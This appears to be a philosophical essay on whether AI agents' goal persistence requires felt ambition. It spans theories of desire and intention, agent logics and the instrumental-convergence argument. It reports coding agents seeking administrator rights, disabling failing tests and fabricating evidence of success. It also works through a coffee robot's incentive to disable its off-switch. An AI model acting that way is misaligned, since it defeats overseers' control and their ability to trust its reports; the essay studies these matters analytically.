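# Felt ambition and functional goal persistence in artificial agents

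## Ambition as a feeling and persistence as a function

Ambition is a strong and lasting wish to succeed, joined to the effort a person makes to succeed. People who achieve a great deal usually feel this wish. They also stay with their goals for years, try again after they fail and take on the side tasks their goals require. The feeling and the conduct occur together so often that everyday speech has one word for both. Artificial agents, computer systems that act towards a goal, might show the conduct without the feeling. This possibility matters to researchers on AI risk because of the argument that a capable agent would have reason to seek power almost whatever its goal. Some critics reply that AI systems desire nothing and therefore would not seek power. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether the argument assumes that the agent feels ambition or only that it persists in pursuing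 its goal.

### One programming job, two workers

Cai, Wang and colleagues (*When Requirements Interact*, 2026) built a large set of programming tasks to train and test AI coding systems. One task involves a command-line tool for the cryptocurrency Skycoin. When a user pays several people at once, the tool divides a quantity called coin hours equally among them. The task is to make the tool divide the hours in proportion to the payments, without changing the results for payments to a single person. The old code caps the hours that a single recipient can get, and keeping that cap for everyone breaks the new rule. Automated tests check the result.

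Suppose an ambitious engineer takes the job and the tests fail. The engineer reads the error message, changes the code, runs the tests again and gets a different failure. To find out which step loses the hours, the engineer writes a small test that nobody asked for. After several more rounds, all the tests pass.

A language-model agent can be given the same job. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what text should come next, using numbers set by training on an enormous body of writing. By itself it produces text and stops. A *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns, so that it can work as an agent. The scaffold passes the task to the model, runs the commands the model writes, adds the output to the text and calls the model again. The scaffold makes a large difference to what the agent can do. *Failure as a Process*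 (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models, most from 2025, on the same tasks under three scaffolds. One of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 19% of the tasks under one scaffold and 40% under another.

From the outside, the agent's work on the Skycoin job looks much like the engineer's. It reads files, edits them, runs the tests and edits again. Cai and colleagues measured how often two Xiaomi models followed a failed test with another edit and another test. The rate was about 77% for both models, and it rose to 86% and 87% after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that scores a model's attempts and makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

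So both workers keep at the job over many steps, try again after failing and take up small aims that nobody assigned, but there is good evidence of feeling only for the engineer. In *Recognizing Developers' Emotions while Programming*, Girardi, Fucci and colleagues (2020) gave student programmers a half-hour task and interrupted them every five minutes to ask how pleasant or unpleasant they felt and how much progress they thought they were making. Across 138 ratings from 23 students, more pleasant feelings correlated with greater perceived progress. The students rated themselves as stuck 63% of the time, and in interviews afterwards they named being stuck more often than any other cause of bad feeling. The study was small and did not select students for ambition, and the correlation doesn't show whether progress improves mood or a good mood helps progress. Still, programmers clearly have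 feelings about how their work is going, and an ambitious engineer may also long for the promotion or reputation that a good repair would bring. An agent can write that it is frustrated, but its training text is full of such sentences, so writing one is poor evidence that it feels frustration.

Feelings can drive people to keep working towards a goal, but distress sometimes sends them away from the task. When Girardi and colleagues asked the students how they dealt with bad feelings, the students mentioned taking a break 17 times, looking for someone to work with 9 times, and changing their approach once. Agents often carry on where a frustrated person would ask a colleague. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sabotaged the environments of solvable repair tasks, for example by making the source folder read-only, so that in many cases only outside help could restore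 progress. In those cases, the agents found enough evidence of the obstacle in nearly every run, yet about a third of the runs continued until they had used up their budget of 80 steps.

### The terms

*Felt ambition* is ambition as an experience: a longing for success or status, with pleasure in progress and distress at failure. *Functional persistence* is the role that drive plays in behaviour, whatever the agent does or does not feel. It has three parts:

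- *Goal maintenance* is continuing to act for the same goal over time and despite distraction. When an agent's behaviour gradually departs from the goal it was given, researchers speak of *goal drift*.
- *Renewed effort* is trying again, often by another route, after an attempt fails.
- *Subgoal adoption* is taking up intermediate aims because they serve the goal already held.

The engineer's extra test is an example of subgoal adoption. The test is an *instrumental goal*, one that an agent pursues only as a means, whereas a *final goal* is one that it pursues for its own sake. Even the whole repair may be instrumental for the engineer, as a step towards promotion.

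An agent can be strong in one part of persistence and weak in another. Among the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, 71% had recovered from at least one error, so renewed effort was common and often succeeded. Among the failed runs, only 18% stopped promptly after the point from which they never recovered. Another 24% spent most of their remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, and 15% kept repeating an approach that had already failed. The agents in these two groups kept going, but their renewed effort was poor. A further 15% mostly fabricated evidence of success, which is activity but not persistence at the assigned goal.

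### What a functional role is

A functional role is the pattern of causes and effects that a state has within a system: what brings the state about, how it combines with other states, and what it leads the system to do. A description of the role leaves open what the system is made of. Functionalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines it, is the doctrine that a state's role in a system, not its internal constitution, makes it the kind of mental state it is. Many philosophers reject this doctrine for feelings such as pain. Talk of functional persistence requires only that drive, whatever else it may be in a person, has a role in behaviour that we can describe separately. Someone who is certain that no computer could ever feel anything can accept this.

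A thermostat's setting plays about the simplest role of this kind. If it is set to 20 degrees, the heating comes on whenever the room is colder. The heating runs for longer if someone opens a window, and if someone changes the setting to 22, the system works towards 22 instead. Because the behaviour depends in this way on one adjustable state, it makes some sense to call that state a goal, and the thermostat has a rudimentary form of goal maintenance. But it has only one response and adopts no subgoals. If the boiler is broken, it keeps sending the same signal.

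A chess engine does more. Many engines choose a move by searching possible continuations and comparing the resulting positions. After an unexpected reply, the engine searches again from the new position and often finds another route to a win. It will give up its queen to force checkmate, and it will go after a pawn because an extra pawn makes a later win more likely. This is renewed effort and something close to subgoal adoption, at a level no human player can match, yet hardly anyone supposes that the engine longs to win. But it acts only on the chessboard, and it has no goal to pursue after the game ends.

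Nobody can list in advance everything a coding agent might do. It may search a project's history, install a missing package or write its own test. In one run Chen and colleagues describe, an agent had to fix a bug in a folder it had no permission to change. It retried the edit, tried to gain administrator rights, worked on a throwaway copy, disabled the failing test and stopped only when its budget ran out. Gaining administrator rights was not part of the assignment, but it became an aim because it would have helped the agent complete the task.

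The state that plays the goal's role is harder to identify in a language-model agent than in a thermostat, where it is the dial. In *The Narrative Continuity Test*, Natangelo (2025) stresses that a language model keeps no information between calls, so the surrounding software, or scaffold, has to resend the whole context each time. He infers that current systems lack goal persistence, by which he means sustaining objectives through disturbances until they are completed, revised or expire. This is a good point about the model on its own, but he is too quick to extend it to the agent, which includes the scaffold. He illustrates the problem with a chat in which a system gives way to its user, and he also analyses cases involving Character.AI, Grok, Replit and Air Canada. But failures in particular systems do not show that a model and its scaffold together cannot hold on to a goal.

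A person who forgot everything each minute could still finish a repair if they reread a full log of the job before every move. In a coding agent, the scaffold's record stores the goal and the model turns it into the next action, so the two maintain the goal together.

### Ambition in psychology

Psychologists who study ambition have mostly had no reason to separate feeling from function. In *Striving for success*, Hirschi and Spurk (2021) adopt Judge and Kammeyer-Mueller's (2012) definition of ambition as "the persistent and generalized striving for success, attainment, and accomplishment", which seems to describe conduct. Hirschi and Spurk also quote Pettigrove's (2007) definition, "a yearning desire to rise that is committedly pursued", which combines a feeling of yearning with the conduct of pursuing it.

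The questionnaires also mix the feeling of ambition with persistence. Hirschi and Spurk's scale has five statements. Two are about striving and having challenging goals, two are about how important great achievements are to the person, and the fifth is "I am ambitious". *A legend in one's own mind*, a leadership study, averaged participants' ratings of seven statements into one score. The statements included wanting others to respect their job highly and being determined to have a very successful career. When such a score correlates with something else, we cannot tell from the score whether the longing or the determination accounts for the correlation.

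Claims about power have the same problem. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a paper on how power affects human behaviour, describes ambition as critical to acquiring, accumulating and retaining power, and defines ambition to include both relentless striving and yearning desire. The claim could be true of people even if only the striving helped them gain and keep power.

### Goal scope and goal source

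The psychologists' concept of ambition includes a particular kind of aim as well as feeling and striving. Hirschi and Spurk describe ambition as aiming at abstract things with no natural end, such as success in general rather than one particular promotion. An agent repairing the Skycoin tool has no such aim, however persistently it works.

*Goal scope* is how much of the world, and how long a stretch of time, a goal concerns. *Goal source* is where a goal comes from and who can change it. A goal can come from a prompt (the text that tells the model what to do), the surrounding software, or dispositions that training has fixed in the model. Suppose a repair agent's prompt tells it to make one set of tests pass, while an expansionist agent pursues an ever larger share of the world's computing power without being told to. If both are equally good at all three parts of functional persistence,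 someone who watched each of them deal with one failed attempt might see no difference. But the repair agent has nothing left to do once the tests pass, and its operator can change its goal at any time by rewriting the prompt. The expansionist agent always has more computing power to pursue, and its operator can't change that goal by rewriting a prompt because it didn't come from one.

A goal's scope and source can vary independently. A prompt can set an open-ended aim, such as raising a firm's revenue for as long as the agent runs, and training can produce a narrow disposition, such as running the tests before declaring a job done.

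An agent's goal and its persistence in pursuing that goal can also come from different sources. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, the prompt supplied each task, while training raised the rate of trying again. Chen and colleagues instead changed the scaffold, adding a tool for handing the problem to a human and instructions that made leaving the task unfinished acceptable. The share of runs that exhausted their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, though one of the eight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool and hardly changed. An operator who can quickly replace an agent's goal may therefore have much less control over how persistently the agent pursues it.

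### Instrumental convergence and the two questions

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to have reason to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Its best-known versions are by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. In Stuart Russell's example, a machine tasked with fetching coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even though nobody built in a wish to survive. Computing power and freedom from interference would likewise help a machine prove a theorem or make paperclips. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", by which he meant only tendencies that will be present unless something counteracts them. In that sense, a person can have a drive to file a tax return every year. Whether a particular system would act on such reasons depends on other things too, including its abilities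 and the scope of its goals.

Put this way, the thesis refers to goals, means and reasons but not to longing. Some theories of desire, however, tie wanting to feeling, so the convergence argument may rely on feeling without mentioning it. Does the argument need anything beyond the functional role of drive? And when critics say that AI has no desires, are they denying something the argument needs?

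## Philosophical and formal accounts of wanting and persisting

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compared Romeo with iron filings. If nothing is in the way, filings move straight to a magnet, and Romeo moves about as straight to Juliet. If a card separates the filings from the magnet, they press against it and stay there, but if a wall separates the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds a way round. Romeo's end is fixed and he changes his path as often as he has to, whereas the filings follow a fixed path that may or may not lead to the magnet. An observer could test for this flexibility without knowing that Romeo is full of longing. James himself took the choice of means to a future end as a sign of a mind, so he was not suggesting that mindless things could pass the test.

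The psychologist Edward Tolman, who ran rats through mazes, built a similar test into his definition of purpose. A rat keeps trying until it reaches the food, and over repeated runs it learns shorter and easier routes. Tolman defined the rat's purpose as this pattern of behaviour and left out its private experience.

### Purpose in machines

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, extended the idea to machines. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their paper to wartime work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. They call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A clock's behaviour is orderly but not purposeful, because it has no final condition to reach, and a roulette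 wheel is designed to behave without purpose. A torpedo that homes in on a ship does behave purposefully. It steers by what engineers call negative feedback, in which the steering depends on how far off target the torpedo is and each correction reduces the error.

A system can constantly correct its course and still miss its target. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that overshoots, corrects too hard, overshoots further the other way and finally misses. They compare it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

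Later philosophers, including Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, looked for what all goal-directed systems have in common, and two properties became standard. *Plasticity* is the ability to reach a goal from many starting points. *Persistence* is the tendency to get back on course after a disturbance. Persistence in this sense is narrower than functional persistence and is closest to goal maintenance.

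Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, proposed a way to measure both. Their formula for persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the thing closer to its goal, and R is the proportion that would do so by chance. A thing that moves at random scores about 0, and one that always moves closer scores 1. Their measure of plasticity is Q = 1/S, where S is the extra length of path that the thing travels for each extra unit of starting distance. If it always goes straight to the goal, S is 1 and so is Q.

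They tested the measures on *E. coli* bacteria swimming towards a chemical attractant, and on one person who searched 40 times with a fingertip for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. In one stretch of the bacteria's channel, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3%) went the right way, against 50% by chance, so P is about 0.05. When the person's finger was between three and four grid units from the heat, 85 of 120 moves (71%) brought it closer, against 44% by chance, so P is about 0.48. The bacteria scored higher on plasticity, with 0.71 and 0.50 for two finishing lines, compared with 0.18 for the person.

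Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. Their measurements only weakly support independence, because the bacterial and human setups differed so much that Lee and McShea themselves reject a direct comparison, and because only bacteria that reached the finishing line counted towards plasticity. In their more convincing thought experiment, one person always has the goal in mind but approaches it in tiny zigzags, so nearly every move helps but the path is still very long. Another person mostly wanders but occasionally makes a long, direct dash to the goal.

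The fingertip searches also show why a low score need not mean a weak drive. On average, the person could feel the heat only from about four grid units away. Between eight and nine units away, P was 0.09. He was presumably just as keen to find the source at that distance, but he had less information. Likewise, an AI agent that wanders because its error messages are uninformative need not have a weak drive. A harder problem is that Lee and McShea's measures require the observer to know where the goal is. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a measure for decision-making systems that can also take a known utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome. Roughly, it captures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues that utility.

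### The marble in the bowl

Critics have often complained that behavioural definitions count too many things as having goals. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and if someone flicks it, it rolls back. It has persistence and plasticity, yet hardly anyone thinks it has a goal.

Nagel replied that the difference lies in how a system's parts interact. When a target ship moves, the sound reaching the torpedo changes, other parts respond, and the rudder turns to compensate. The marble has no parts that respond to one another in this way. The biologist Ernst Mayr instead distinguished systems that follow an internal program from those governed only by natural laws.

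Both replies exclude the marble, but accounts based on mechanism don't easily cover some clear cases of purpose. Israel Scheffler pointed out that people have searched for the Holy Grail, and a Grail that doesn't exist can't provide feedback. Douglas Ehring objected that Nagel's account requires a system to be capable of reaching its goal, which rules out impossible goals. The natural answer to Scheffler is that a representation of the Grail guides the searcher. Similarly, a coding agent told to satisfy two contradictory tests can compare each result with the task description for as long as it runs, although no program could pass both.

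Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also require that the system's behaviour can go wrong by standards that arise within the system itself. A marble that stops against a crumb, for example, has not made a mistake by any standard of its own. Lee and McShea set aside the question of what counts as goal-directed, since they offer measures of goal-directedness but no cut-off.

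James's test works quite well on the marble. If a ridge is fixed across the side of the bowl, the marble will stop behind it, as the filings stopped behind the card, because it won't roll uphill to get lower later. So it has a crude form of goal maintenance, but no second route and no subgoals. Subgoal adoption matters most for the question of power-seeking, because gaining resources for the sake of something else is a subgoal. The breadth of the behavioural definitions is therefore a problem for those who worry about AI as well as for their critics, because evidence that a system returns to its course is not evidence that it will take up new means. Nate Soares, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, uses "wanting" in a more demanding behaviourist sense, to mean reliably steering back towards a target whatever obstacles arise.

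### Does such a system desire anything?

The answer depends on what desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is action-based, and holds that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. If Nora desires tea, other things being equal, she will put the kettle on. She will probably also enjoy the thought of tea, but on this theory the enjoyment is not part of the desire. Pettit's *Desire* (1998) describes a similar account, which characterises desire by how it works with belief to produce action, not by any particular feeling.

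Dennis Stampe's nervous tennis player is a problem for the action-based theory of desire. The player believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and this belief makes him serve that way. He is therefore disposed to do what he thinks will bring about a double fault, though he doesn't want one. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau's version of the theory avoids the problem. It defines a desire as a state whose function is to produce action that satisfies it, and producing double faults is not the function of the player's belief. Another objection is that people seem to desire things that no action could bring about, such as never having been born. Defenders of the theory can reply that these are wishes rather than desires.

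Pleasure-based theories hold that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson supports this view with an imaginary species, the Weather Watchers, who are rooted to the spot and watch the sky. They hope for sunshine, feel glad when it comes and feel disappointed when it rains, but they can't act and have no disposition to act. Strawson thinks they plainly have desires about the weather. If he is right, desire doesn't require any tendency to act, and the Weather Watchers are the reverse of the agent at issue here, because they have feeling without any functional persistence.

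The main difficulty for pleasure-based theories is that pleasure seems to be an effect of getting what one wants, so the desire would be a separate thing that helps to cause the pleasure. Pleasure also may not have to be conscious. *Pleasure and Desire*, a post on a philosophy blog, argues that it does not, citing the reward signals that deep brain structures receive from the gut after a person eats sugar or fat. The post also distinguishes affective desires, which involve pleasure, from goal states, and criticizes many philosophers for conflating the two.

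Timothy Schroeder explains desire in terms of learning. He thinks the central role of the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system is to drive a kind of unconscious learning. On his account, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive this reward-based learning. Action and pleasure are normal effects of desire, but a creature could in principle have desires without them. Critics find it hard to accept that something could desire sunny days without enjoying them or being moved to do anything about them.

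This theory is hard to apply to language-model agents. Reinforcement learning uses reward to change a model, but a separate program usually computes the reward, and the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) normally stay fixed once the model is in use. An agent could therefore work hard on a repair without having, at that time, any desire in Schroeder's sense. Someone might answer that the model and its training program together formed the learner, but then the desire would belong to that larger system rather than to the agent doing the repair.

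Holistic theories require only that a creature have enough of the usual features of desire, without making any one of them essential. The theories give these verdicts:

| Theory of desire | An agent that persists but feels nothing | A Weather Watcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action-based | Has desires, if some of its states work as beliefs | Has only wishes |
| Functional | Has desires, if design or training gave some of its states the function of producing action | Has none |
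| Pleasure-based | Has none, if pleasure must be felt | Has desires |
| Reward-based | Has desires only if representations of its goal drive its learning | Has desires on the same condition |
| Holistic | Depends on how many features are enough | Depends on how many features are enough |

A pleasure theorist can deny that an artificial agent desires anything and still agree with other theorists about what it will do next, because the denial is only about whether a state should be called a "desire". Predicting that the agent will not persist requires a further claim about causes, for instance that nothing can drive behavior as motivation does without feeling. John Searle's claim that motivation requires consciousness might be such a claim, depending on what he means by motivation.

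### Intention and its three roles

Even on an action-based theory, desire explains only part of persistence. People desire many things that conflict, and most of their desires lead to nothing. When someone settles on a course of action, they form an intention, which Michael Bratman (1987) treats as an element of a partial plan that they fill in as they go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains that an intention is more than the strongest desire of the moment because it involves commitment.

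Suppose a driver can get home by a bridge or a tunnel and likes them equally. Her desires don't settle the matter, so she decides on the bridge. She then stops comparing the routes unless something important comes up, and works out how to pay the toll. When a colleague asks for a lift to a place beyond the tunnel, she says no because she can't do that and take the bridge. Her intention makes her less likely to reconsider, leads her to reason about means, and rules out conflicting options.

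Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* explains why it can be rational to resist reconsidering an intention. People have limited time and attention and need to coordinate with others, so they can't keep reopening every question. Much of this stability comes from habit, not from deliberating about whether to reconsider. An AI agent with a limited number of steps has a similar reason to stop weighing its options and carry out its plan.

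Resistance to reconsideration corresponds to goal maintenance, and reasoning about means leads to subgoal adoption. Ruling out conflicting options supports both, since it stops an agent from taking up a new aim that would defeat the old one. Renewed effort depends on another of Bratman's requirements, that agents keep track of whether their attempts succeed (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007, *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*). After a failure, the agent keeps its intention and is disposed to try again, as long as it can still find a plan.

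Bratman defines none of these roles in terms of feeling. He was writing about human planners, who do have feelings, so his account doesn't establish that a machine can have intentions. It does describe what we would have to find in a machine that had them. It also suggests that commitment can restrain an agent as well as drive it. If an agent's plan includes staying within its permissions, the plan rules out gaining administrator rights, however useful those rights would be.

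### Commitment as a rule for giving up

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), turned Bratman's ideas into a logic that could serve as a specification for artificial agents. They define commitment by the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. An agent x has p as a *persistent goal* if x has the goal that p come true later, x believes that p is not true now, and x will not drop the goal before coming to believe either that p is true or that p will never be true. In symbols:

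P-GOAL(x, p) ≡ GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE[BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p)]

BEL stands for belief, ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and □ for "always". BEFORE[a, b] means that if b ever comes true, a comes true first.

The definition leaves out action as well as feeling, so an agent can maintain a goal while doing nothing. Munindar Singh showed that this causes trouble. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent keeps a goal for ever. Suppose an agent adopts a very unlikely goal and never comes to believe it impossible. Under the definition, the agent can then drop the goal only if it believes the goal has come true. Since it must drop the goal eventually, it must come to believe this, and if it is never wrong when it does, the goal does come true. The logic therefore guarantees success even if the agent has done nothing to achieve it. Creel and colleagues repair the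 theory by assuming that, unless an agent finds its goal impossible, it eventually forms a plan that it expects to work and is about to carry out.

Singh also found that agents in this logic can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. Intending an action means having the persistent goal of having just done it. A lumberjack who has just swung an axe believes that he has just swung it, so he can't have that goal for the second swing. Creel and colleagues answer that each swing aims at a different result, because the second cut has to be deeper than the first. Similarly, a coding agent that edits a file and reruns a test uses the same command but aims at a new result.

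In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) treat belief, desire and intention (BDI) as three separate states. Their logic represents the future as a branching tree of options and distinguishes trying to do something from succeeding at it. It also separates what an agent intends from the side effects it expects. A patient who believes that a filling always hurts can intend to have the filling without intending the pain. Similarly, an agent that expects a task to leave it with more computing power has not necessarily adopted gaining that power as a subgoal.

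*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* distinguishes three policies for giving up:

- A *blind* agent drops an intention only when it believes it has achieved it.
- A *single-minded* agent also drops an intention when it no longer believes it can achieve it.
- An *open-minded* agent also drops an intention when it no longer has the goal behind it.

Suppose three agents, one of each kind, are trying to restore a deleted file from a backup server. The server refuses the first connection, and all three try again. Then each of them reads in a maintenance log that someone erased the only backup last week.

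The single-minded agent concludes that it can't restore the file and gives up. The open-minded agent also gives up, because in Rao and Georgeff's logic an agent must believe its goals are achievable, so restoring the file is no longer one of its goals. The blind agent may give up only when it believes it has restored the file. But an agent in this logic can't intend what it believes is impossible, so the blind agent can stay consistent only by rejecting what the log shows, and it keeps trying to connect.

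Now suppose the backup is intact, but the owner writes that she no longer needs the file. The single-minded agent restores it anyway, because the task is still possible. The open-minded agent stops if its goal depended on what the owner wanted. If training had given it a goal of restoring files whether or not anyone needed them, her message would make no difference. Whether an open-minded agent is easy to stop therefore depends on the source of its goal.

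The coding agents that used up their budgets in Chen and colleagues' sabotaged environments behaved rather like the blind agent. The comparison is loose, because those tasks could still have been completed with outside help.

Cohen and Levesque call an agent *fanatical* if it keeps a goal until it believes the goal is achieved or unachievable. The label can be confusing, because this agent is equivalent to Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent and is much more reasonable than their blind one. Cohen and Levesque also describe *relativized* commitment, which an agent may drop if some further condition holds, such as the owner no longer needing the file.

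### How much commitment is best?

In *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette described a simulated world they built to test such questions. A simulated robot acts on a grid that changes unpredictably, and the experimenter can adjust both. They hypothesized that the best way for an agent to manage its own deliberation depends largely on its environment.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested commitment in a simplified Tileworld in 1991. Holes appeared on a grid and later vanished, and the agent scored points by reaching them in time. They judged each agent by the share of available points it scored. They varied how fast the world changed, how long planning took and how many steps of a plan the agent carried out before it reconsidered. A *bold* agent finished its whole plan before reconsidering, while a *cautious* agent reconsidered at every opportunity. When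 planning took time, bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds, because cautious agents spent so much time planning. As the world changed faster, bold agents more often kept heading for holes that had gone, and cautious agents overtook them.

For example, suppose a hole is 12 steps away, and each step and each act of planning takes one clock tick. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 13 ticks. The cautious agent plans before every step and needs 24. But if the hole vanishes at the end of tick 6, the cautious agent finds out on tick 7 and picks a new target, while the bold agent walks on to the empty spot and can't plan again until tick 14.

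If an agent can notice without losing any time that its target has gone, it can avoid both kinds of waste. It arrives after 13 ticks if the hole stays and plans again on tick 7 if the hole vanishes. This agent follows the single-minded rule of keeping a goal until it achieves the goal or learns that it can't. To follow the rule, it needs a record of its target and a way to check whether the target is still there.

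## What the instrumental-convergence argument assumes

The instrumental-convergence argument assumes agents whose success depends on whether people let them keep running and on how many resources they have. An agent in Kinny and Georgeff's Tileworld had no reason to seek power, however persistent it was, because nobody could switch it off and nothing it picked up on the way to one hole would help it reach the next.

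### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's thesis

Steve Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games of chess as possible against good players. Someone tries to unplug it. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he points out that an unplugged robot wins no games, so an agent that maximizes expected utility will adopt the subgoal of staying plugged in. If it believes the person will keep trying, it has a reason to kill that person, and nothing in its utility function counts against doing so. More computing power and money for chess tutors would also help it win, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

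In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro expects such tendencies in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He gives part of the reason in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up its resources and gaining nothing by its own standards. Omohundro thinks a system able to redesign itself would remove such flaws until it behaved like the rational agent of economic theory. He also expects it to protect its utility function. A chess robot, for example, would resist being altered to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

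Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is more cautious about rationality. He notes that an agent with inconsistent beliefs may lose little by them if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who will exploit them. His case rests on the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with many different final goals would share some of the same means. He lists these means as survival, keeping the same final goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

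In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the two theses to outline a case for fearing that the default outcome of creating a superintelligence is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, notes that Bostrom hedged most of these claims and never set out the argument explicitly. A reconstruction from both writers might run:

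1. The agent has a final goal and ranks its options by how well it expects them to serve that goal.
2. At least part of the goal lies in the future.
3. For most such goals, in most situations, the agent would do better if it stayed in operation, kept its goal and had more resources.
4. The agent can work this out and has some means of securing these things.
5. Neither the cost of securing them nor anything else the agent values outweighs the gain.
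6. So the agent will probably try to secure them.
7. If it is capable enough, it will go far enough to take power away from people.

### What they say about emotion

Both men deny that the argument depends on human-like emotion. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) complains that audiences have called his reasoning anthropomorphic or said it applies only to emotional systems. He replies that the drives apply to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees, companies and bacteria. Bacteria are a poor example, because a bacterium can't work out that survival would serve its goals. If it protects itself, it does so because evolution favoured bacteria that did.

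Omohundro's 2008 talk does include a feeling, but one meant to restrain an AI rather than drive it. He imagines designers who try to stop an AI from rewriting its own code by making the idea nauseate it. He predicts that the AI would treat the nausea as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a second system to do the work. That doesn't follow if the AI values leaving its code alone, because the aversion is then part of its goals rather than an obstacle to them. But he is right that a narrow aversion is easy to get around, since an AI that objects only to editing itself would not object to a helper doing the editing.

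Bostrom warns against anthropomorphism before he states either thesis. He borrows Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of old magazine covers that show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists assumed that an alien with a different evolutionary history would share human tastes. Bostrom thinks an AI could be stranger still, because even an alien would have evolved and might care about food, injury or reputation. An AI's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom also dislikes Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests a felt tug that willpower can sometimes resist. He allows that some highly intelligent systems may have nothing that clearly plays the role of human beliefs and desires.

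Omohundro's own comparisons have probably encouraged the reading he rejects. He says the chess robot would behave like a paranoid sociopath obsessed with chess, but the comparison depends on the robot's lack of concern for other people, not on any passion for the game.

### The coffee robot with numbers

Russell's coffee robot, which he described in Scientific American, is simple enough to work through with invented numbers.

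Suppose that delivering one coffee is worth 1 and that there is a 0.1 chance that someone will switch the robot off first. Disabling the switch makes the delivery certain but takes a little time, which reduces the value by 0.02. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. Disabling it has an expected value of 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, so the robot disables it.

Now suppose its designers add a penalty of 0.2 for tampering. Disabling the switch is then worth 1 − 0.02 − 0.2 = 0.78, and the robot leaves it alone. In general, if a delivery is worth V, the chance of interference is p, the cost of disabling the switch is c and the penalty is k, the robot disables the switch when

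pV > c + k

In the next case, the robot has one delivery to make each day for ten days, with the same risk each day, and once someone switches it off it stays off. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected total is 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰, or about 5.86. If it disables the switch at the start, its total is 9.98, or 9.78 with the penalty.

| Situation | Leaves the switch alone | Disables it |
| --- | --- | --- |
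| One delivery | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| One delivery, with the penalty | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Two deliveries, with the penalty | 1.71 | 1.78 |
| Ten deliveries | 5.86 | 9.98 |
| Ten deliveries, with the penalty | 5.86 | 9.78 |
| No deliveries left | 0 | −0.02 |

The penalty that deters the robot from disabling the switch for one delivery is too small for two. To deter it over ten days, the penalty would have to be more than 4.12, the value of about four deliveries. If the deliveries never end, no fixed penalty is large enough, because the robot's expected total never passes 9 with the switch intact but grows without limit with the switch disabled. After the last delivery, being switched off no longer reduces the robot's total, so it has no reason to disable the switch.

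Whether the robot disables the switch depends on how far ahead its goal reaches, not on how long the robot runs. Suppose the penalty applies and the robot gets a new goal each morning, to make only that day's delivery. It then compares 0.90 with 0.78 on each of the ten days and never disables the switch. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* appeals to similar limits, arguing that AI systems can have conditional goals under outside control.

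Russell and his collaborators have proposed another remedy, which is to make the robot uncertain about what its owner wants. Suppose the owner reaches for the switch only when the coffee would do harm, which happens one time in ten, and the harm counts as −1. A robot that aims at what she wants gets 0.90 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.78 if it disables the switch. It does better to let her stop it because her wish to do so is now useful information. This works only if the robot believes she is a good judge of when to stop it.

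### What does the work

Five features of the example produce the incentive, and removing any one of them can remove the incentive as well.

**The robot ranks its options by what happens later.** A machine that follows a fixed route to the kitchen might make just as many deliveries, but it doesn't compare possible futures, so it has no basis for choosing one in which it stays on.

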